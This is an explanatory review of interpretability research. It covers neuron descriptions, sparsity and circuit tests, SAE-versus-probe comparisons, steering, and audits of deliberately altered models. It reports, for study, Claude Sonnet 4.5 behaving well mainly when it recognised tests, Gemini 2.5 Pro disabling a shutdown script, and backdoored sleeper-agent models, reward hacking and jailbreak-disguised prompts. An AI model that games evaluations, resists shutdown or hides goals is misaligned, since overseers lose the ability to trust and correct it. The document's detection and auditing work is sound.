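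The texts of Tigges and colleagues met a much higher standard by activating the neuron more strongly than any passage in the corpus. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 100 million passages of 100 tokens, so a new passage with no special connection to the neuron would have about a one in 100 million chance of beating them all. The description must therefore contain something that drives the neuron. A judge's lenient reading can't explain the result, because the activation is measured.

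However, a record-breaking text, like any synthesised input, shows only what happens at the extreme, and it doesn't show that the description is complete. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all pets and the description is "dogs", every text about dogs will make it fire, and the test will never show that it also fires on cats. Tests on top examples favour descriptions that are too broad, since "animals" fits every firing of the same neuron. Huang and colleagues avoided both problems by writing new phrases from the description and collecting real firings from a corpus.

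The text should come from a fresh model that gets only the description, because an agent that has already experimented on the neuron may remember which phrases worked, even if they aren't in the description. The tester should also count every attempt, not just the best one.

### Predicting a firing without knowing its purpose

A description can predict when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" predicts when the neuron fires perfectly in both cases.

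The "John" neuron is a real example. A judge who knew that it fires on text about password cracking and the Gospels could predict many of its firings without knowing that it promotes "John".

The 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues doesn't show that the judge can predict a neuron's effect. In an ablation test, the judge supplies only the activation, and the network multiplies it by the neuron's own output vector. Perfect simulated activations for the "John" neuron would restore its whole effect, even if the judge couldn't predict that effect.

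Descriptions therefore need a separate test against the neuron's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, score descriptions both on what triggers a feature and on how the feature changes the model's output. One of their methods amplifies the feature and finds the tokens whose probabilities change most. They found that combining a description of the inputs with one of the outputs sometimes revealed a meaning that neither had alone. For a neuron, a tester could show the judge two lists of promoted words, one from this neuron and one from another, and ask which matches the description. The description "computer security and scripture" would give the judge little help in identifying the list that includes "John".

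A description can also predict a neuron well when the neuron has more than one job. For example, "chess openings or tax law" could almost perfectly predict a neuron with those two unrelated jobs. A table of the neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary might also predict well without explaining anything. OpenAI used such a table as a comparison. Limiting the description's length rules out such a table, but a tester who wants to know how many jobs a neuron has must still count them.

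If the judge and the describer are copies of the same model, they may also interpret a vague phrase in the same way, while a person reads it differently. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and note that more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description with such wording could score well even though it misleads the people it is for. OpenAI checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, which is reassuring, but people can prefer a description and still use it to predict the neuron's behavior badly.

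Weaknesses shared by the describer and the judge can also make a simple neuron look unpredictable. Language models read tokens instead of letters. Most of the mistakes Huang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's test sentences involved descriptions of form, such as spelling. If a neuron fires on words with a certain letter pattern, the describer may miss the pattern and the judge may fail to apply it.

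Using a judge from a different developer helps, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. Having people predict when a few dozen neurons will fire would be a better check. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language, so no one has to interpret them. This would work well for "2000 but not 2001", but a program for "sarcasm" would probably need a language model inside it.

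## Do the firings that inspectors read matter to the model?

A judge can predict a neuron's firings perfectly from its description even if the model hardly uses the neuron. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and measured how much worse the networks became. Some neurons were easy to interpret because they fired only on images of one category, such as cats. Others fired on a seemingly random mixture of burgers, giraffes and planes. Deleting the easily interpreted neurons did no more harm than deleting the others.

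The result is narrow because neurons counted as easy to interpret only if they responded to only one category. A curve detector fires on clocks, wheels and many other things, so it would count as confusing, even though it is among the neurons researchers understand best. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a specialized neuron matters. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common categories and a neuron helps with only one of them, deleting that neuron can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

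Deleting neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that back each other up. Suppose the right answer needs a score above 3 to win, and three neurons each add 2. Deleting any one of them still leaves 4, so each looks useless, but deleting two leaves only 2 and the network fails. Morcos and Barrett found signs of such backup. Networks that classified new images well withstood the deletion of large groups of neurons much better than networks that had merely memorised their training images.

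A later study of another old image classifier, AlexNet, is also unfavourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, because AlexNet distributes its representations over many neurons. In 2026 several groups intervened on language models and got more encouraging results.

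### Switching off the weak firings

Tigges and colleagues removed weak firings instead of whole neurons. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

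The 320 surviving neurons differ from token to token, so the model couldn't do without any fixed 92.2% of its neurons. But at any one token, most neurons contribute little. This supports the inspectors' practice of reading mostly strong firings, which are both the easiest to describe and the ones the model depends on most.

However, a 2.9% rise in average loss can include much larger rises on a few tokens. If the loss was 2.0, it is now 2.058. If the rise were spread evenly over all tokens, the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%, which is hardly noticeable. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token there would fall by a factor of about 330. The average is the same in both cases, but the second would matter to anyone studying rare behaviour.

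inneratom-ai turned the test round. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. It covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six of them mixtures of experts. The dense families gave these results:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
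|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest has 36 times as many neurons, though, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The share is the right figure for deciding whether a network is sparse, but the number matters more for working out how the model arrived at a particular word.

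Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit, which is 2.9% of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is tighter and takes more neurons to meet. For example, the loss can rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3.0, but only by 0.058 in one that starts at 2.0. This is unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase.

Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, if the shared expert's neurons are counted as kept. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. So the shared expert also has many neurons that contribute little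 at a given token, and a weaker version of the original claim still holds.

### What a zero takes away

Setting an activation to zero is a crude intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt the right answer most. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had much the same effect when Yavuz reworded the questions or asked ten new ones.

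These neurons help the model recall capitals by the usual standards, but the lead hardly changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and differing from their average by only about 0.12. The model depended on this nearly constant value, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about France or Sweden.

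Zeroing a neuron doesn't show whether it carries information about the text or supplies such a constant. In the sparsity tests, removing some of the weak firings may have done damage only because the researchers replaced a steady value with zero, in which case a model could manage with even fewer neurons than the tests suggest. Some of the strong firings that the researchers kept may also be constants. An inspector could correctly describe such a neuron as firing on everything, but that wouldn't help explain why the model predicted one word rather than another. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on a similar text, avoids the problem.

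### Sorting firings by their circuits

A neuron's strong firings may serve different functions in different texts, so Tigges and colleagues trace each firing's connections to earlier and later neurons and work out from this small circuit what the neuron computed. They then cluster the circuits and call each cluster a mode. testingthewaters describes a mode as a context in which the neuron fires, paired with a reason for firing.

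One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose that it fires on "Denver", "the Rockies" and "a twister touched down". In the first two cases, neurons for places drive it, and its output goes to neurons that help to name a US state. In the third, neurons for weather drive it, and its output goes to neurons for storm damage. The method could then use these circuits to sort the firings into two jobs, whereas a list of topics might suggest three.

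Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. The rest had only a few, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. A single or dominant mode is better evidence that a neuron has one function than a set of similar-looking texts is, because it reflects how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode. Two firings with different causes and the same effect will count as two modes if the method gives more weight to causes, and as one if it gives more weight to effects. Weighting modes by their total influence also makes rare ones look unimportant. A mode that occurs once in a million tokens will get almost no weight, even if it determines the model's answer whenever it occurs.

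### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap judge neurons mainly by their output vectors, which they read with the J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues. As *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) explains, the average Jacobian behind the lens includes the effect of each position in a text on itself and all later positions. The lens can therefore show words that the neuron makes more likely later in the text, as well as those it makes more likely to come next. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the result as a first-order estimate of the model's expected future outputs. Such an estimate is reliable for small changes, but a strong firing can be a large change.

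Suppose the J-lens gives a neuron scores of 0.9 for "bishop", 0.8 for "checkmate" and 0.7 for "tax". By this estimate, whenever the neuron fires with an activation of 3, it raises the three words' scores by 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1. It raises the chess words and "tax" together, whether the text is about chess or tax law. Superposition would make such neurons common, since each neuron would have to represent part of several unrelated features.

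Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or fewer comes from auditing a sample of cases for this kind of mixture. They also tested their readings by switching neurons off. Someone who wants to know what a neuron does to the model can reasonably judge by the output, but they won't learn from it which of several causes made a neuron like the "John" one fire.

The lens also limits what such an audit can find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the lens reads single tokens, although many concepts take several. It works best in the middle of a model, between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier layers give noisy readings, and later ones give just the word the model is about to produce. If a neuron adds chess and also something that no single token expresses, an auditor who relies on the lens will probably see only chess. The true share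 of mixtures could therefore be higher than 1%, though it would have to be far higher to match the picture from 2023.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes sense, because an early contribution stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. If the direction that promotes "Paris" in layer 12 promoted something else in layer 20, an inspector would need a separate dictionary for every layer and would struggle to tell which neurons work together.

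### Facts without a single home

Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that although a fact is usually spread over many neurons, those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, one might expect neurons for France, landmarks and capital cities, each of which makes "Paris" a little more likely. An inspector can read such a fact, but only by reading many neurons.

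Research on layers rather than individual neurons supports the first half of this. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to retrieve an attribute of an entity. The layers often weren't consecutive, and the models had more than one way to retrieve the same fact. Switching off one route may therefore leave the answer unchanged, just as deleting one of three neurons did in the earlier example.

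Neurons that represent an entity may be easier to find than neurons that represent facts about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond selectively to one entity, such as a person, by ranking neurons on how consistently they fired across different prompts about it. In every model, the candidates were mostly in early layers. Consistent firing doesn't show that the model uses a neuron, so they also tested whether the candidates play a causal role in recalling facts. Early neurons could identify the subject of a question while later neurons jointly produce the answer.

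### From readable parts to an explanation

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading a correct description of each, at one per second, would take 79 hours. The reader would still have to work out how the neurons together produced the word, and there are about 41 billion pairs among them. Strong firings carry much of the model's computation, but an explanation also has to leave out whatever doesn't matter to the question and keep the connections that do.

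One way to shorten the list is to ask a narrower question. Arora and colleagues asked only how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. They scored each group, or circuit, on two measures:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

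Here m is the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. It is measured in the full model, with only the circuit working, with only the rest of the model working, and with neither working. Neurons that aren't working are held at their average activations. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit, 0.2 with only the rest and 0 with neither, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

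About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both scores close to perfect. Neurons still did somewhat worse than features from sparse autoencoders when they were found with integrated gradients, an older method that averages derivatives over several steps between two sentences. The gap closed with RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as linear for the sentence at hand and needs only one backward pass. Some of the earlier evidence that neurons are a poor basis for circuits may therefore have come from a poor way of finding the right neurons.

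These 100 neurons are compatible with the hundreds of thousands in the sparsity tests because the two counts answer different questions. Arora and colleagues were explaining a difference between two forms of a verb. They held the other neurons at their averages, which can preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. They also left the attention blocks working. In the sparsity tests, the other neurons were set to zero, and the goal was to preserve the probabilities of all possible next tokens in any kind of text.

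The same approach works for a short chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. On questions like this, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

However, finding a small group of neurons that changes an answer doesn't show that it is the only one. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" without 18 particular neurons. The probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24, compared with 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three much smaller models to find out how many neurons in such a group are necessary.

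Yavuz wrote 20 questions that need two steps, like the riddle, and used the 10 or 11 that each model could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the question asks only for the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In most cases the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096.

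The whole group was seldom necessary to change the preferred answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On some other questions, one was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Two people who found different subsets could therefore write different, convincing accounts of how the model answers the same question.

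Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure, but Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Copying in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so the neurons' effect came partly from disrupting that answer, not only from bringing in "Simba".

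The effect of a subset of neurons was usually a little smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and only 22 of the 2,112 pairs that Yavuz examined interacted strongly enough to be distinguished from noise. If the effects of neurons in larger models also mostly add up, researchers won't have to study billions of combinations separately. However, the models in this experiment had between one and two billion parameters, and each group had only 12 neurons.

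In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and used gradients to pick the five most important neurons in each layer for each prompt. They linked neurons that were picked together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and a program divided the resulting graph into communities. They then tested each community on ten million new prompts. A community passed if zeroing it substantially changed the model's prediction and if zeroing almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly intact.

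The clearest example is a community of six neurons in six layers that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally continues with "essential". Without the six neurons, "crucial" becomes more likely than "essential". The researchers measured how much the model's predictions changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On prompts ending in "an", the median divergence was 4.99 without the six neurons. When the researchers instead kept these six and four others that are important on many kinds of text, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

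Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, because they are redundant. A researcher who deleted neurons one at a time, as researchers did in 2018, would have concluded that none of the six was important.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other communities, for tasks that include closing brackets, copying a file name from earlier in the text, and multiplication. But the communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve of the 32 layers on 3.3%. These figures are low partly because the test is strict. A prompt can't count if removing the layers doesn't change the model's prediction, and communities could have at most 128 neurons. The search may also have missed some groups. Shilov and colleagues leave open the possibility that many computations can't be reduced to a small group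 of neurons, however readable each neuron is.

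## Does reading neurons help on tasks whose outcome is known?

Readings of individual neurons may be good enough to use even if many computations can't be reduced to a few readable neurons. We can test this without a list of the network's features, by checking whether a filter based on the readings catches harmful requests, or whether an auditor using them finds a behaviour that someone trained into a model.

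### The case for practical tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They judged their progress by how closely an SAE copied a model's activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they think this slowed them down. A perfect copy would have been very useful but was unrealistic, and they couldn't tell how useful a slightly better imperfect copy was. They learned more from trying to use SAEs. For example, they had predicted that a classifier based on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't.

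They now recommend measuring progress on a "proxy task", an objective task that stands in for a goal researchers can't test yet, such as finding the hidden aims of a future model. They would choose a task only if success on it would convince them they were closer to the goal. The task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model misbehaves can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then make the change. But the result shouldn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. If a feature has causal effects and seems, from its summary page, to represent awareness of being tested, they consider that weak evidence. It is better evidence if adding a vector made from prompts about tests makes a model blackmail people more often.

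Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

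Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end of a project, but not for guiding the research. The Sonnet work began because the team was curious what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Inspecting neurons fits this order well, because the inspector can look around without a target, as Olah and colleagues did in InceptionV1, but still has to show afterwards that the readings are useful.

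### Right for the wrong reason

A method can succeed at a task even if the explanation behind it is false. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) describes a case close to this. The researchers had collected harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the SAE features that best separated them responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. Suppose an inspector had found a neuron for question marks and labelled it "harmless requests". The neuron would have sorted these prompts well, which would have seemed to confirm the label. But it would also have classified "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" as harmless.

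The Sonnet result has a subtler problem of the same kind. The vector might have contained something related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't believe this happened, but they say researchers have to check for it.

Failure on a task is also ambiguous, because a neuron can be described correctly and still not help with the task. For example, "V shape" could be exactly the right description of neuron 4e:55 even if the neuron is a poor detector of cats.

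A tester can check whether the descriptions contributed to a success by shuffling them between neurons, as Chen did, and having an agent pick neurons using the shuffled descriptions. If these neurons work as well as the original picks, the descriptions were irrelevant to the success. If they work much worse, the descriptions contain real information, though they may still be incomplete.

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about its effect on the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods carry extra burdens and then compete with methods that don't, so work survives if it reaches the required score, whether or not it produces understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, partly because such understanding makes it much easier to tell what is going on. Nanda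 and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. They also think some researchers should keep doing undirected science, but disagree among themselves about how many.

For neurons, the two sides are partly answering different questions. A score on a practical task is direct evidence about whether reading neurons is worth the effort, but only indirect evidence about whether neurons are the natural units of a network, since a useful tool can be based on a rough or even mistaken theory.

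### The simple method to beat

A score also means little until someone has tried the same task without interpretability. DeepMind's study of harmful requests is a good model of how to make this comparison. Its rival method was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's residual stream at some token. The researchers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, without having to interpret anything.

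To make the task hard, Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless by changing what the model had to do with them, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and task changes that did not appear in training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe reached 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the test prompts.

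The SAEs did worse. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They had also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations, and on unfamiliar prompts its AUROC was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's. The ordinary probe put roughly one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, so the probe on the copy got about one in 20 wrong. The copy had evidently lost information that the task needed.

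The comparison is convincing partly because the researchers had invested heavily in SAEs and gave them a good chance. They trained the SAEs further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. An SAE feature exposed the difference in question marks, and the researchers removed such differences before training. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

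Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE classifiers on many datasets under difficult conditions. The SAEs sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent gain. They also looked promising for finding flaws in datasets until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools, such as reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) reports that good results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had looked hard for a strong competing method, although they had wanted SAEs to do better.

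These results leave open which features the model contains. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it. Or the model may represent it simply, and the SAE may have missed it. Smith and colleagues think several such causes contributed. Whatever the cause, the SAE was the wrong tool for detecting harmful intent, and a neuron detector that beat an SAE would still need to be compared with the linear probe.

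### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap made roughly this comparison for neurons in their second post. They had an agent or a simple search pick neurons in open-weight models by their readings, then used those neurons to detect harmful text, with no further training or labelled examples. The simplest detector uses one neuron, such as one that responds to explosives, and flags a text if the neuron's activation passes a threshold at any token.

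The neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, which compares a text with a description or example of the target. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The first comparison is more informative about the readings. A keyword filter for "kill" will flag a question about how to kill a frozen program and miss a threat in polite language. The activation of a neuron in the middle of a model can depend on the rest of the sentence. If the descriptions had been useless, the agent would have picked neurons more or less at random, and random neurons would be unlikely to beat a sensible list of keywords. The readings must therefore have captured something about when these neurons fire.

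Trained classifiers outperform the neurons, but this is only weak evidence against the readings. A classifier is trained on examples of exactly what it should catch and can combine thousands of activations, while a correctly described neuron may cover only part of "harmful text". Still, someone with a good set of labelled examples has little reason to use the neurons instead. They are more attractive for detecting a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples, though a language model can now write plausible examples quickly.

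A language model could also read the text and judge it. Reading a neuron takes less compute, since the model being studied calculates its activation anyway, but so does using a probe. Goodfire's researchers have done much to revive the study of neurons, yet Goodfire built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that these probes can detect reward hacking efficiently, in real time and at scale.

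### Neurons as steering vectors

For steering, the researcher uses the other half of the neuron. They take its output vector and add it to the residual stream whether or not the neuron is firing:

new x = x + c × w_down

The number c sets the strength and sign of the steering. It would have to be negative for the neuron from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to promote "John". A trained steering method needs examples of the wanted behaviour, whereas a neuron's vector already exists and the researcher only has to find it. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

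This is a better result than the one for detection, because the neurons roughly matched trained methods without any training. It also tests whether the words a neuron promotes are a good guide to the model's behaviour. The J-lens might show that a neuron makes words like "idiot" and "stupid" more likely, but the vector could make the model discuss insults instead of becoming rude.

But steering tests only what the neuron adds, not when it fires. A reading of the "John" neuron could pass while being completely wrong about which inputs make it fire. Success also doesn't show that the neuron is a special unit of the model, since any other vector pointing in nearly the same direction would have nearly the same effect. Steering results need to be compared with those from random vectors of the same length, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

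Prompting, the simplest method, outperformed the methods that steer through activations in *AxBench*, so a method that matches trained vectors doesn't necessarily match the best one available. Steering remains useful where a prompt would defeat the purpose, as in the Sonnet audit, where telling the model that it isn't being tested might well have the opposite effect.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter even when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

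### Finding what someone planted

Without a list of features to check against, the closest thing to an answer key is a model that researchers have deliberately altered, called a model organism after the mice and flies used in biology. They train a behaviour into the model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

Shone and Dunlap used models with three kinds of alteration:

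- **Backdoors:** the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the prompt, such as a particular phrase.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in many other situations.
- **Subliminal learning:** a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even when these are something as bland as lists of numbers.

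They compared each neuron of the altered model with the same neuron in the original. Further training, or finetuning, changes the weights but leaves every neuron in its place, so neuron 2,760 of layer 28 exists in both versions. They looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to come across the trigger by chance.

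The method depends on another of their findings, that finetuning reuses the functions neurons already had. Suppose someone trains a model to insult anyone who mentions a lighthouse. If the model learned this by connecting "lighthouse" to an existing neuron for insults, the neuron's old description still applies, and the auditor can use it to decide what to suspect. The old description would be misleading if finetuning had given the neuron a new function. Comparing the two versions also lets one person spend an afternoon reading the 50 neurons that changed most, instead of years inspecting every neuron of an 8-billion-parameter model.

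Reading neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers can check the auditor's answer because they know which behaviour was trained into the model, but they don't know which neurons should be responsible for it. An auditor could misread half the neurons on the list and still name the right behaviour if the other half led them to it. The test therefore checks the readings as a whole and doesn't confirm any single description.

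Searching the training data is an important alternative to reading neurons. In an earlier exercise, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had teams look for it. Nanda and colleagues admire this work, but point out that a small fraction of the documents in the teams' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Subliminal learning is a harder test for this approach, because a search through lists of numbers would find nothing odd. An auditor may also have no access to the training data. There are alternatives to reading neurons within interpretability too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to translate activations into text. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned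 model, and could succeed without that model's training data.

Simple probes are another alternative to reading neurons. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a linear probe on models with a backdoor that made them pursue a dangerous hidden goal. The probe predicted when the models were about to do so with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers built it without using any information about the trigger or the behaviour. They used generic pairs of exchanges, such as asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous and having it answer yes or no.

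However, a probe of this kind only flags a possible problem, and the auditor still has to find out what the model is doing and why. It may not help control the model either. Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's post. It was no better than random directions at switching off the backdoors. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The models differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't conflict, but they show why we shouldn't assume that a probe or neuron that works for detection will also work for steering.

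### From planted behaviour to the natural kind

A planted behaviour differs in several ways from one that a model develops by itself, and most of the differences make the planted one easier to find.

The auditor of a finetuned model can compare it with the original. But a tendency to deceive might develop gradually throughout training, along with everything else the model learns, so there would be no version without it to compare against. Narrow finetuning can also leave unusually strong traces. When researchers trained a small Gemma model on false facts about baking cakes, they could decode the change in its activations into words such as "culinary", even on unrelated web text. A change like that is hard to miss, but a behaviour that develops naturally may not leave such a strong trace.

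Participants in an audit exercise also usually know that there is something to find, which encourages them to settle on the most suspicious neuron. An exercise should therefore include some models that had only harmless finetuning, for the same reason that an audit of neurons needs meaningless cases.

Nanda and colleagues consider model organisms far from perfect but worth using. They are warier of exploring them without a specific goal, because an artificial model may have quirks that real ones lack. With real models, they would try the simplest methods first. In one case, they wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutting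 down took priority, it always complied. The simple methods had worked, so the researchers did not go on to methods that look inside the model, which take a lot of resources on one that large.

That explanation passed a test even though nobody had planted the behaviour. A neuron reading can gain support in the same way, by leading to a correct prediction about an untried prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar approach before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. They had no known answer to compare this with, so they checked such cases with independent methods. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a known answer, because two methods can make the same mistake, but it is usually the best evidence available for behaviour that nobody planted.

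Researchers at Transluce, which produced both the neuron descriptions of Choi and colleagues and the verb circuits of Arora and colleagues, have reportedly said that descriptions and circuits were still insufficient for explaining complex behaviours. This is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but Nanda and colleagues make a similar complaint about interpretability in general, which they say struggles with long chains of thought and with agents working in complex environments. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to account for the form of one verb, whereas an agent might write 10,000 tokens before it disables a shutdown script. At 100 neurons per token, an explanation of the same kind would list a million firings.
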